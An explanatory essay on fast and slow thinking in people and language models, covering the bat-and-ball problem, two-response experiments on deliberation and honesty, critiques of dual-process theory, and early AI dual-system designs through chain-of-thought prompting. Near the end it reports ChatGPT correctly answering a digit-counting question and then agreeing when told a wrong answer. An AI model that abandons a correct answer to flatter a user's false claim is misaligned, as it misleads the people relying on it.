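# Fast and slow thinking in language models, and whether deliberation makes them more truthful

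## Fast and slow thinking, and how a language model answers

Psychologists have long distinguished fast, automatic thinking from slow, effortful thinking. Theories based on this distinction are called dual-process theories, and the two kinds of thinking are popularly known as System 1 and System 2. AI researchers have borrowed these labels for language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model can answer a question at once or write out some reasoning first. Writing out reasoning makes the answer longer and slower to arrive, and researchers can test whether it also makes the answer truer.

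The standard illustration of the two kinds of thinking is a short arithmetic problem. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? Most people think of 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs x, the bat costs x + 1.00, so 2x + 1.00 = 1.10, and the ball costs 5 cents.

Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, made this the first item in a three-item test of whether people check the first answer that occurs to them. Another item says that 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes and asks how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets. People say 100 minutes, but the correct answer is 5. In the last item, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days. Asked when it covered half the lake, people say day 24, but the correct answer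 is day 47. Each item has a lure, a tempting wrong answer that Frederick expected people to give. The items require only school arithmetic, yet of 3,428 respondents, mostly American students, 33% got all three wrong and only 17% got all three right. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the highest-scoring site, just under half got all three right.

Frederick had several reasons to think that the lure comes to mind first, and that people who answer wrongly aren't just bad at algebra. The lures dominated the wrong answers. In the margins of the answer sheets, respondents had often crossed out 10 cents next to a 5, and never the reverse. People who answered 10 cents also thought the problem was easier. They guessed that 92% of others would solve it, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62%. People also do far better when told that a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together,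 that the banana costs 13 cents more, and asked for the price of the bagel (12 cents). This comparison seems to be the strongest evidence, since the algebra is the same but no answer comes to mind immediately.

### What separates the two kinds of thinking

Theorists differ in how they explain what happens between 10 cents and 5 cents. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, gave one of the more careful explanations, partly to correct earlier ones, including their own. Stanovich had introduced the names System 1 and System 2 in 1999. Both men later dropped them because they suggest exactly two systems in the brain, whereas fast thinking covers many unrelated processes, including emotional reactions, associations learned by long repetition, and rules practised until they become automatic. They now write of Type 1 and Type 2 processes, as many psychologists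 do.

On Evans and Stanovich's account, a Type 1 process is autonomous, meaning that it runs whenever its trigger occurs, whether or not the person wants it to. It makes little demand on working memory, the small store in which people hold and manipulate what they are currently thinking about. A Type 2 process needs working memory for what they call cognitive decoupling, which means holding a supposition apart from what one believes. For example, someone might think "suppose the ball did cost 10 cents; then the bat would cost $1.10." The person has to keep the supposition in mind long enough to work out a consequence, without adopting it as the answer.

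The other features on the familiar lists are speed, consciousness, bias, and whether the thinking follows rules or associations. They often accompany one type of thinking or the other, but they don't define it. People most readily use speed to tell the types apart, but Evans and Stanovich consider it a fallacy to infer from a quick response that a Type 1 process produced it. This matters for language models because the most visible difference between a model's "fast" and "slow" answers is how long they take.

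Bias is the other misleading correlate. Evans and Stanovich say that perhaps the most persistent fallacy about these theories is that intuition is to blame for all bad thinking and that reflection leads to correct answers. How often intuition errs depends on the environment. In what they call a benign environment, a person has practised with useful cues that nobody is rigging, so fast responses are mostly fine. A hostile environment lacks such cues, or contains other people who arrange cues for their own profit, as supermarkets do with their shelves. The bat-and-ball problem is a small example of a hostile environment, because $1.10 splits so neatly into a dollar and 10 cents that people mistake the split for the solution. Slow thinking can also go wrong, as when people reason at length towards the conclusion they started with.

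Evans and Stanovich favour what they call a default-interventionist account of how the two types work together. A Type 1 process quickly supplies a default answer, and Type 2 thinking may then intervene. If it doesn't, the person gives the default answer. In the bat-and-ball problem, 10 cents comes to mind first. Someone who feels sure of it writes it down, while someone who checks finds that $1.00 and 10 cents differ by 90 cents, not a dollar, and has to work out another answer.

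So to correct a wrong first answer, people must both override it and find a better one, and they can fail at either step. Whether they check it depends partly on how right it feels. The more confident people are in a first answer, the less time they spend rethinking it, and Evans and Stanovich note that this holds even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy. Checking successfully takes ability as well as willingness.

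In a rival model, both types of thinking run at the same time and resolve any conflict at the end. Evans and Stanovich object that the fast process would always have to wait for the slow one, and that working memory is too limited to use on every decision. Other psychologists reject the division into types altogether. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on Evans and Stanovich's article, argues that the default-interventionist model looks much like the opposing single-process account.

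### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training sets the weights, and answering a question does not change them. The network works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given the text so far, one pass through the network yields, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Software picks a token, usually a likely one, and adds it to the end of the text. The network then runs again on the longer text, and the process repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end.

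The network computes P(v | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, x), the probability that the next token is v given the input x and the tokens already written, in the notation of *Reasoning on a Spectrum* (Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues, 2025). The probability of a whole answer is the product of these terms, one per token. Only the text itself and stored intermediate results carry over from one token to the next, and the software stores those results to avoid computing them twice.

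A direct answer is one the model gives without writing any reasoning first. If someone gives a model the bat-and-ball problem and asks for only the number, the model chooses between 5 and 10 in the same pass that produces the number. That pass goes through the same number of layers whether the question is easy or hard. For a factual question, such as the year a minor politician was born, the answer has to come from the model's weights unless the model can search or has a document to read. Researchers call facts stored in the weights parametric knowledge.

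Alternatively, the model can write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each token of the trace is fed back in as input. By the time the model answers, its input may include "2x = 0.10", which it only has to halve to get 5 cents. The network performs the same operation for every token in the trace and the answer, but the answer now depends on the trace as well as the question, and more passes through the network come before it.

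That gives a compact way to see how a trace could help or hurt. Write a for an answer and r for a trace. Then

P(a | x) = Σ P(r | x) · P(a | x, r),

where the sum runs over all the traces the model might write. In words, the chance of a correct answer is an average over traces, with each trace counting in proportion to how likely the model is to write it. Take some invented figures. Suppose that a model, answering directly, says 5 cents 40% of the time. Suppose that 80% of its traces set up the equation, after which it answers 5 cents in 95% of cases, and that the other 20% open with "the ball costs 10 cents" and go on to defend it, after which it answers 5 cents in 10% of cases. The chance of a correct answer is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 78%, nearly double the direct figure. Now let only 30% of the traces set up the equation. The chance drops to 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.10, about 36%,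 and the model would have done better to answer at once. Nothing in the mechanism guarantees that the traces a model tends to write are ones that lead somewhere good.

In the most common usage, a direct answer counts as System 1 and an answer after a reasoning trace as System 2. Ziabari and colleagues instead used the names for two styles of answer, one relying on a mental shortcut and the other analytical, and trained two small models on examples of each. They deliberately matched the lengths, at about 82 tokens for the shortcut answers and 84 for the analytical ones, so their "System 1" does not mean a shorter text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a handbook for engineers, calls all large language models System 2 because they produce text token by token. It uses System 1 for programs that turn an input into a decision in one or a few passes, such as a classifier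 that labels an email as spam. These usages differ even on whether a chatbot that replies "10 cents" is thinking fast, so a result about "System 1" is hard to interpret without knowing which usage its author had in mind.

### Reasoning models and their settings

Any capable language model will write a reasoning trace if asked to work step by step. A reasoning model does so by default because its developers trained it to, usually with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a large number of problems, many of which have answers that a program can check, such as those in mathematics and coding. The training procedure then adjusts the weights so that the kinds of trace that ended in a correct answer become more likely. In its simplest form, this procedure rewards only the final answer, not the steps. It also doesn't directly address questions such as the politician's birth year, where the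 weights either contain the fact or don't.

Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one is a poor test of reasoning, because the two differ in training, and often in size and age, as well as in whether they write a trace. A hybrid model, whose reasoning the user can switch on or off, allows a much cleaner comparison because the same weights answer the same questions both ways. But with reasoning switched off, the model may still reason in its visible reply before answering, unless the experimenter asks for the answer alone. Its developers may also have put more work into one way of answering than the other.

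Many reasoning models also have a setting for how long they reason, called reasoning effort. Some offer levels such as low, medium and high, which they have been trained to match with shorter or longer traces. Others take a token budget, which caps the length of the trace. Researchers can also control the length directly, by cutting a trace short and requiring an answer, or by blocking the end of the trace so that the model keeps writing. Cutting a trace short differs from choosing a low setting, because a model at a low setting has been trained to stop early, while one that is cut off may be halfway through a calculation.

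### What counts as a truer answer

Truthfulness means saying what is true and not saying what is false, and a model can do one while failing at the other. A model that replies "I don't know" to every question never says anything false, but it is useless. Always guessing produces some extra right answers and a great many wrong ones.

To account for both demands, researchers sort a model's replies into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in which the model declines to answer. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, and the hallucination rate is the share of all questions that it answers wrongly. Abstentions count as neither right nor wrong. When a test doesn't allow them, as with most multiple-choice tests, the two measures add up to 100%, so reporting one is enough. When the model may abstain, one measure can change without the other changing.

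A single score can be badly misleading. Suppose a model is asked 100 factual questions twice, once with short reasoning and once with long.

| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Questions attempted | 50 | 80 |
| Right answers | 35 | 40 |
| Wrong answers | 15 | 40 |
| Abstentions | 50 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 35% | 40% |
| Hallucination rate | 15% | 40% |
| Share of attempts that are right | 70% | 50% |

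Long reasoning has higher accuracy, 40% to 35%, but a much worse hallucination rate, because wrong answers rose from 15 to 40. The model attempted 30 more questions and got 5 more right and 25 more wrong. A reader who sees only the accuracy would conclude that longer reasoning had improved the model's knowledge, when mainly the model had declined fewer questions.

Which setting is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses k points, short reasoning scores 35 − 15k and long reasoning scores 40 − 40k. The two are equal at k = 0.2, so long reasoning is better only if a wrong answer does less than a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. That may be true for someone brainstorming quiz questions, but it is hard to believe for someone looking up a drug dose.

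Studies define "hallucination rate" in different ways. Some divide the wrong answers by the attempts, which here gives 30% and 50%. Others divide them by all the questions the model failed to answer correctly, including abstentions, which gives 23% and 67%. Both pairs of figures describe the same 200 replies, so rates from different studies can be safely compared only when the denominators match.

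Honesty, unlike accuracy, means not asserting what one takes to be false, so a person who writes 10 cents in good faith is honest but mistaken. To judge a model's honesty, an experimenter needs more than the right answer. They also need independent evidence of what the model takes to be true, such as its reply to the same question in neutral circumstances, to compare with what it asserts under pressure or with an incentive to mislead. More reasoning could in principle improve accuracy without changing honesty, or even give a model more opportunity to construct a convenient falsehood.

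Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. Of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 70% confidence, 70% are right. If the model in the example had stated 70% confidence in every answer it attempted, it would have been perfectly calibrated with short reasoning and overconfident by 20 percentage points with long reasoning. A model that knows very little can still be well calibrated if its stated confidence is correspondingly low. Users can rely on a well-calibrated model's stated confidence to decide which answers to check.

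### Two comparisons

Claims that deliberation makes models more truthful tend to conflate whether some reasoning is better than none with whether more reasoning is better than less. Either can be true without the other. A few lines of working might correct a model's answer to the bat-and-ball problem, while several more pages might add nothing or lead the model to abandon the right answer.

Evans and Stanovich make a similar distinction in people. They treat whether someone engages in Type 2 thinking at all as a difference of type, and how carefully someone does it as a difference of mode. Modes vary continuously, since a person can work through a problem slowly and carefully or quickly and casually. The parallel with turning a language model's reasoning on or off and adjusting its length is loose, but it is a useful reminder that not every result about longer traces is a result about reasoning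 as such.

The comparisons also call for different experiments. Running a hybrid model with its reasoning on and then off tests whether reasoning helps at all. To measure the effect of more reasoning, the experimenter has to vary its length deliberately, using the same model and questions. If a model's longer traces end in more mistakes, that doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused them. Models tend to write more when a question is hard, and they get hard questions wrong more often whatever the length of the trace, so the pattern would appear even if the extra reasoning did no harm.

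## What experiments on people show about deliberation

When AI researchers call a model's written reasoning System 2, they also borrow the expectation that slow thinking makes people more accurate. Psychologists have tested this and found mostly modest gains on classic reasoning problems.

On the default-interventionist account, someone who correctly answers 5 cents to the bat-and-ball problem usually thought of 10 cents first and then corrected it. For a long time there was little evidence for this order. *Fast logic?* (Bago and De Neys, 2017) points out that Frederick described crossed-out answers without saying how common they were. Correct answers to such problems also take longer on average than wrong ones, and people make more mistakes when they have only two seconds to respond. But people who think slowly from the start, and never consider the tempting wrong answer, would produce the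 same pattern.

### Answering twice

Bago and De Neys used the two-response method to observe the order directly. Participants give the first answer that comes to mind, then see the same problem again and take as long as they like to give a final answer. The first answer is informative only if participants had little chance to deliberate, so experimenters add time pressure and a mental load (something else to hold in working memory).

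Bago and De Neys ran four online experiments with a total of 419 people. In one they only asked for a quick first answer, and in the others they imposed a three-second deadline, a memory load, or both. They chose three seconds because people in a pre-test took nearly that long just to read the question and click on an option. The load was a pattern of four dots in a three-by-three grid, which participants had to remember while they answered.

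Some of the problems were about probability. For example, someone drawn at random from a sample of 995 engineers and 5 boxers is described as "strong". Is this person more likely to be an engineer or a boxer? A boxer fits the stereotype, but an engineer is more likely because the sample contains far more of them. Other problems were about logic, and people had to judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises. For example, "roses are flowers" is true, but it doesn't follow from "all flowers need water" and "roses need water". The tempting answer was wrong in half the problems, as in these two examples, and right in the other half, which Bago and De Neys used for comparison.

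Averaged over the four experiments, people's answers to the problems with a wrong tempting answer came out as follows.

| Quick answer, then final answer | Probability problems | Logic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong, then right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Wrong, then wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Right, then wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

On the probability problems, 74.8% of the correct final answers had been correct the first time, as had 87.6% on the logic problems. These figures should have been close to zero if people who reason well typically start with the tempting wrong answer and then correct it.

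The table also shows that accuracy rose with the extra time, from about 33% to 40% on the probability problems and from about 46% to 48% on the logic problems. People corrected roughly one in seven of their wrong quick answers on probability and one in nine on logic, but they also abandoned slightly under a tenth of their right ones.

Guessing does not seem to explain the right quick answers. Someone guessing between two options would be right half the time, but when the tempting answer was the correct one, people were right both times on 90% of probability problems and 73% of logic problems, far more often than guessers would be. Individuals were also consistent from one problem to the next. Right quick answers were, if anything, slightly more common under load. If the load had made people guess more, their scores on the easier comparison problems should have dropped, but those scores barely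 changed.

People might still deliberate a little within a three-second deadline. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) acknowledges that this can't be ruled out, because dual-process theory doesn't specify how many seconds of thought count as deliberation. However, shortening the deadline and increasing the cognitive load typically hasn't changed the results.

Psychologists call these fast, correct responses logical intuitions. The name may be too strong, since De Neys notes that people could be responding to surface features that tend to accompany valid conclusions, without working out whether the conclusions are valid. *Reasoning and cognitive control fast and slow* (2023) describes the same pattern in the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. In *The Smart System 1* (2019), Bago and De Neys used seven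 studies of the bat-and-ball problem to argue again that correct answers are often intuitive.

In one study, people had to justify both their quick first answer and their final one. People who were right immediately often struggled to explain why, whereas people who were right after deliberating usually could. So part of deliberation is finding reasons for an answer the person already has, and that answer can be wrong. The two-response method can't distinguish people who stayed wrong because they hardly thought from people who thought hard and defended their mistake.

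Frederick isn't persuaded that most correct answers are intuitive. In *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, the cognitive scientist Nick Byrd describes a 2023 paper by Meyer and Frederick that draws on 59 studies and more than 73,000 participants. When Meyer and Frederick told online participants outright that 10 cents was wrong, nearly half still gave that answer. Since both sides accept that some people get the correct answer without reflection, Byrd takes the dispute to be about how often this happens and how. In his own studies, in which people thought aloud, the rate of correct but unreflective answers ranged from about 20% to 80%, with the bat-and-ball problem at the high end.

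A 2020 study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll, which De Neys cites as one of the largest on reasoning bias, tested people on a wide range of classic problems. Limiting their ability to deliberate cut their accuracy from 62% to 52%. Deliberation was therefore useful, but people kept more than four-fifths of their accuracy when it was limited.

### True and false headlines

Judging news headlines is closer to the question of truthfulness than solving logic puzzles, because the reader has to assess a claim about the world using what they already know, whereas a puzzle contains everything needed to solve it. Headlines also bring in politics, which might lead people to deliberate for some purpose other than finding the truth.

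Dan Kahan, a legal scholar, has argued that people use deliberation to protect their political identity. On this view, reflective people are better at finding reasons to believe what suits their side, so more thinking should make partisans more polarised. Part of his evidence is that highly numerate Americans are more divided over climate change and gun control than less numerate ones. Kahan and colleagues also varied whether the information they presented suited a participant's politics, and this influenced numerate participants' ratings more than those of less numerate participants.

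Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, tested this claim against the more traditional one that deliberation helps people notice falsehoods. They recruited 1,012 people online and showed each 16 headlines taken from social media. Half were true and half false, and each half had equal numbers favourable to Republicans and to Democrats. Participants judged whether each headline accurately described a real event.

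Some participants answered once, with no time limit. The others answered twice. They first had seven seconds to answer, the average time people in a pre-test took to read a headline, while also remembering a pattern of five dots. They then saw the headline again and could think about it freely before answering again.

After thinking, people believed fewer of the false headlines and about as many of the true ones. Bago and colleagues measured this in odds, the chance that someone calls a headline accurate divided by the chance that they don't. The ratio of the odds for true headlines to the odds for false ones was about 1.4 times as large after thinking (a coefficient of 0.36 on a logarithmic scale, 95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.52). In a preliminary experiment on 623 people with politically neutral headlines, it was about 1.6 times as large.

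People favoured headlines that suited their party by about the same margin before and after thinking, whereas Kahan's account predicts that the margin should grow. The estimated change in the margin was 0.004 on the same scale, with an interval of −0.16 to 0.17, so a change by a factor of more than about 1.2 in either direction is unlikely.

Bago and colleagues provide a better test of what deliberation does than Kahan, because they changed how much the same person could deliberate. Kahan's evidence is mostly about which people are more polarised, and numerate people may differ from others in many ways, including how closely they follow politics. For headlines, even the comparison between people favours the traditional view. People who scored higher on Frederick's test were better at telling true headlines from false ones, and the relationship was stronger in their final answers than in their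 quick ones.

The participants in this experiment weren't a representative sample, and they believed few of the false headlines to begin with. Bago and colleagues acknowledge, citing Kahan, that the people most susceptible to misinformation may have been missing. Headlines also contain little detail for a partisan to dispute. Reflection might make people better at finding reasons to dismiss a table of statistics, such as flaws in how it was compiled, but an experiment with headlines doesn't test that.

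Giving a hasty first answer also seems to have affected people's final answers. When headlines went against their politics, people who answered only once, without time pressure, told true from false better than people who gave a rushed answer first and then reconsidered. The two-response method may therefore understate the benefit of deliberation. This could also apply to the logic and probability problems, though final accuracy on those was similar to that in earlier studies that asked each question only once.

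### Honesty under time pressure

In studies of honesty, participants already know the truth, so time to think can affect only what they choose to say. Experimenters pay people in a way that rewards lying and make some of them answer quickly.

Experiments conflict on whether deliberation makes people more honest. Köbis et al. (2019) review evidence that honesty is the intuitive response. In 2017 Valerio Capraro found that people were less likely to send another player a deceptive message under time pressure, and he and two colleagues reported the same effect in 2019. Other researchers found that people lied less for their own profit while doing a demanding memory task. But in 2012 Shalvi and colleagues found that time pressure made people less honest. Their participants rolled a die in private and received more money for reporting a higher number, and those who had to report quickly claimed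 higher numbers.

In brain imaging studies, regions involved in self-control become more active when people lie on instruction. This shows that lying takes effort once someone has been told to do it. It doesn't settle whether honesty is intuitive, because resisting a tempting lie may take effort too.

*Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (Köbis et al.) then combined the experiments in two meta-analyses, one of how many people lied (73 results from 12,711 participants) and the other of how much they lied (50 results from 6,473 participants). Pushing people towards intuition raised the odds of lying by a factor of about 1.5 when the victim was abstract, as when misreporting a die roll costs only the experimenter's budget. If 30% of people would lie after reflection, for instance, about 39% would lie on impulse. Intuition had no detectable effect when the lie harmed a specific other person.

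Köbis et al. suggest that people have an impulse to take the money and an impulse not to hurt anyone, and that these cancel out when there is someone to hurt. This would explain much of the disagreement, since Shalvi's participants had no particular victim and Capraro's did. It doesn't explain why Capraro found that haste made people more honest, when the average effect in experiments like his was close to zero. There were also fewer experiments of one kind than the other, and results varied widely even among similar ones. We can't infer from these results how a language model would behave, since the explanation rests on human impulses.

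### Are there two kinds of thinking?

Describing these experiments as a comparison of intuition and deliberation assumes that there are two kinds of thinking. Several psychologists deny this, including Keren and Schul, and Kruglanski and Gigerenzer, who argue that a single kind of process could explain the same evidence.

Their main objection concerns the lists of features that textbooks give for each type. Fast thinking is supposed to be unconscious, associative and evolutionarily old, and slow thinking conscious, rule-based and recent. In a philosophy thesis, *The Unity of Higher Cognition*, Sorensen (2016) argues that if the two types really exist in nature, these features should regularly occur together. But they often don't. For example, adults judge the size of familiar numerals automatically, in about a fifth of a second, although written numerals are too recent for people to have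 evolved to process them. Several studies also suggest that unconscious racial attitudes follow rules. Dropping a feature from the list can resolve a few such mismatches, but if they occur across most of the list, there is little reason to speak of two types.

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer offer an alternative called the unimodel, which treats features such as speed as matters of degree, so that processes can fall between the supposed types or mix their features. Sorensen argues that if the unimodel explains people's behaviour equally well, psychologists should prefer it because it is simpler. Melnikoff and Bargh (2023), in *Hoist by its own petard*, go further and recommend giving up dual-process theory. They argue that nobody has shown that the two systems exist, and that if the systems don't exist, the long-running puzzles about how they interact disappear.

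Evans and Stanovich reply that such critics attack a whole class of theories and not any particular one. Their own theory treats only two features as defining, autonomy and the use of working memory, so mismatches among the others don't refute it. They also cite support from experiments, studies of individual differences and neuroscience. The reply seems fair, but with only two defining features, a psychologist who knows that a process is autonomous can no longer expect it to be unconscious and associative without separate evidence.

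### What starts deliberation, and what stops it

De Neys has a different objection, which he says applies however many kinds of thinking there are. He rejects what he calls exclusivity, the assumption that some responses can come only from deliberation. His main evidence is the two-response experiments. He also cites studies in which people who give the tempting wrong answer tend to take longer and feel less confident than on matched problems with no conflict, even under load, as though they had some sense of the right answer. A few studies have failed to find this effect.

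Exclusivity also creates a logical problem. According to the usual explanation, people start to deliberate when their intuitive answer conflicts with the answer that deliberation would give. But they don't have that second answer until they have deliberated, so the conflict can't be what prompts them to start. Adding an earlier stage of light deliberation to detect the conflict doesn't solve the problem, because that stage would have to find the right answer itself, which would make heavier deliberation unnecessary.

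De Neys proposes instead that intuition can supply both answers, each with a certain strength between 0 and 1, and that people deliberate when the strengths are too close. If I₁ and I₂ are the strengths, uncertainty is

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|,

and deliberation starts when U rises above some threshold. Take some invented strengths for the bat-and-ball problem and a threshold of 0.7. Someone who feels 10 cents at 0.9 and 5 cents at 0.3 has an uncertainty of 0.4, and answers 10 cents without further thought. Someone who feels them at 0.7 and 0.6 has an uncertainty of 0.9, and stops to think.

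Deliberation then changes the strengths, and it ends when uncertainty drops below the threshold again. Suppose the second person checks the arithmetic, and the strength of 10 cents falls to 0.2. Uncertainty is now 0.6, so they stop and answer 5 cents. If they instead find a plausible argument for 10 cents, its strength rises to 1.0. Uncertainty is again 0.6, so they stop with the wrong answer. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is true, so the model allows for both correction and rationalisation. It also fits the finding that people who change their answers were less confident in them at first and spend longer reconsidering.

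De Neys presents the formula as a first sketch. It gives two weak intuitions, each with a strength of 0.1, the same uncertainty as two strong ones at 0.9, though a conflict between weak intuitions hardly seems worth much thought. He suggests multiplying the result by both strengths, which gives 0.01 for the weak pair and 0.81 for the strong pair. But when a problem is so unfamiliar that no intuition comes to mind, both strengths are zero. The revised formula would then predict no deliberation, even though, by De Neys's account, the person has no other way to find an answer.

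Sherman and Klein (2023) question whether the model is simple enough or falsifiable enough. The philosopher Aliya Dewey argues that exclusivity can be stated coherently if it concerns which response a person selects, not which responses occur to them. The two-response results count against that version too, to the extent that people actually selected the right answer before they could deliberate.

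Feiman (2023), in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence*, agrees with De Neys about exclusivity but objects to the kind of problem the whole debate relies on. Setting one mental process against another shows little about how well either works alone. Frederick's banana-and-bagel problem, for example, suggests that failing the bat-and-ball problem is poor evidence about a person's ability to do algebra.

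De Neys thinks that logical intuitions, if people have them, come from practice. Children, for example, learn fractions slowly and with effort, but after years of use some of what they worked out becomes automatic. People with greater cognitive ability may then do well on these problems more because the right answer comes to them first than because they are good at correcting a wrong one. Some early training studies are encouraging, but De Neys acknowledges that there is still little direct evidence that deliberate reasoning becomes intuition in this way.

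## How the distinction was carried over to AI

An early AI program to borrow the distinction also relied on the idea that practice turns slow thinking into fast thinking. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) say that people who study a board game learn in a loop, in which good intuitions suggest which lines of play to study and repeated study improves the intuitions. They built a program that learned Hex this way. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board.

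The program's fast part was a neural network that chose a move from the current position without looking ahead, which Anthony and colleagues compared to System 1. Its slow part, corresponding to System 2, was tree search, which simulates many continuations from the current position (10,000 per move in their experiments). The search gives more simulations to moves that have done well so far, then plays the move it has tried most often. They trained the network to predict what share of the simulations each move would receive, so that it learned to approximate the result of a search without running one.

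They then used the network to guide the search. Each move a in a position s received a bonus of

w · π(a | s) / (n(s, a) + 1),

where π is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of simulations that have already tried it, and w was set to 100. A move that the network rates at 30% starts with a bonus of 30, which shrinks to 0.3 after 99 simulations. So the network's guess matters most at the start, and the results of the simulations gradually replace it.

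The trained network alone won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from. Search guided by the network won 97% of games against unguided search, whereas unguided search with twice as many simulations won only 56%. Anthony and colleagues repeated the loop from scratch, and the final program beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion program. Slow thinking had a big advantage here because every simulated game ended in a definite win or loss, a signal that a language model doesn't get when it reasons about a politician's birth year.

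*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, similarly compares learning to System 1 and planning to System 2, but claims only a crude resemblance between human and artificial thought.

### From one program to a research programme

In a December 2019 keynote at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called current deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) System 1 and future deep learning System 2 (Bengio, 2019). In his slides, he described System 1 as intuitive, fast, unconscious and non-linguistic, and System 2 as slow, logical, conscious and linguistic. A chatbot's direct answer fits neither description well, since it is fast but made of language.

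*Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (Booch, Fabiano and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by researchers at IBM, instead drew a "very loose parallel" between System 1 and machine learning, and between System 2 and symbolic AI. Symbolic programs apply explicit rules to explicit facts, as a program that checks a proof does.

They also pointed out where the parallel fails. Human fast thinking includes some common sense and a basic grasp of cause and effect, which machine learning seemed to lack. Human slow thinking can handle only one complex task at a time, but a machine might run several at once. They left open whether AI needed two sets of capabilities or more than two. They suggested that a machine should switch from fast to slow when the fast part finds no solution, when a mistake would be dangerous, or when someone needs an explanation.

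### A proposer and a checker

Nye, Tessler and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Coherence and Consistency in Neural Sequence Models with Dual-System, Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, built a dual-system model around GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 tended to contradict itself when it wrote stories, and it gave the wrong answer of 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem. Nye and colleagues treated its sentences as System 1 proposals and added a System 2 to check them, including in simple stories about people moving objects between rooms.

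1. GPT-3 receives ten example stories and the story so far, and proposes the next sentence.
2. GPT-3 receives a different prompt and translates that sentence into a command. "Mary dropped the apple there" becomes drop(Mary, apple).
3. An ordinary program compares the command with its record of where everyone is and who is holding what. It applies a few rules, such as that a person can be in only one place at a time.
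4. If the command breaks a rule, the program discards the sentence and GPT-3 proposes another. Otherwise the program adds the sentence to the story, updates its record and returns to the first step.

Suppose Daniel has just picked up the apple. The program rejects "Mary dropped the apple there" because its record shows that Daniel has the apple, but it accepts "Daniel went to the patio". Across 50 stories, it rejected 53.1% of the proposed sentences, so GPT-3 wrote roughly two sentences for each one accepted.

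The same program could answer questions about where an object was. On 200 test stories, GPT-3 alone got 29% right, while GPT-3 with the program got all of them right. With the program, GPT-3 only translated the story and the question into commands, and the program looked up the answer. The improvement came from handing the problem to a program with exact rules, not from having GPT-3 think for longer.

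Nye and colleagues also tested more natural stories about families. Another language model wrote the sentences, with up to ten attempts at each, and a logic solver rejected any that broke rules such as that nobody can be both a person's parent and their uncle. When the model wrote most of the story itself, the share of stories without a detected contradiction rose from 36.4% to 93.5%. The solver also detected the contradictions, so this figure partly measures how well the system satisfied its own checker. Human judges provided better evidence. About 80% of the time, they preferred the replacement to the sentence the solver had rejected. When the checker was a neural network instead, the judges' preference was no longer clearly different from chance.

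The checker tests whether a story is consistent, and a consistent story can still be false. It could check claims about the real world only if someone gave it the relevant facts. Nye and colleagues acknowledge that people must write the rules by hand and that the method works best when only a few things need tracking. The two labels also overlap, because GPT-3 writes the sentences as part of System 1 and translates them as part of System 2.

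### Must the slow part be symbolic?

Gronchi and Perini (2024), in *Dual-process theories of thought as potential architectures for developing neuro-symbolic AI models*, also equate System 2 with symbolic processing and credit Bengio with the same view. But in the abstract of *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, Bengio looks forward to new deep-learning architectures for reasoning and planning and doesn't mention symbolic programs, so his System 2 could also be a neural network.

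Gronchi and Perini hope that psychologists' disagreements about how fast and slow thinking interact can suggest designs for AI. A neural network whose output passes to a symbolic program resembles the default-interventionist account, in which slow thinking may correct a fast answer. A system that runs both parts independently and combines their results resembles the parallel account. They also compare De Neys's idea of logical intuitions with neural networks that solve maths or chess problems unaided, and ask what the symbolic part is for if such networks succeed.

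One of their examples suggests that adding a symbolic tool isn't enough to make a chatbot reliable. In November 2023 they asked ChatGPT, connected to a program that solves maths problems symbolically, how many times the digit 9 appears in the numbers from 1 to 100. It correctly answered 20, but when they told it that the answer was 19, it agreed.

In *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture* (2024), the cognitive scientist Ron Sun compares language models to human intuition and instinct. He thinks they need a separate component for explicit, symbolic thinking, and proposes combining the two in larger computer models of the mind. His theory separates explicit from implicit knowledge by how each is represented, not by speed. Explicit knowledge consists of symbols that people can state and manipulate, while implicit knowledge is spread across many parts of a network. On this view, making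 a language model slower would not turn its intuition into explicit thought.

### Reasoning as text

In 2022 researchers found a much simpler way to get something like slow thinking from a language model, which was to have the same model write more text, without a symbolic checker or second network. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google introduced chain-of-thought prompting, in which they put a few worked examples in the prompt, each with the steps written out, and the model imitated them. This raised the share of school maths problems that Google's largest model, PaLM, solved from 18% to 57%. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues then showed that adding "Let's think step by step" could also produce large gains, without any examples. They called the arithmetic and symbolic problems it helped with "system-2 tasks".

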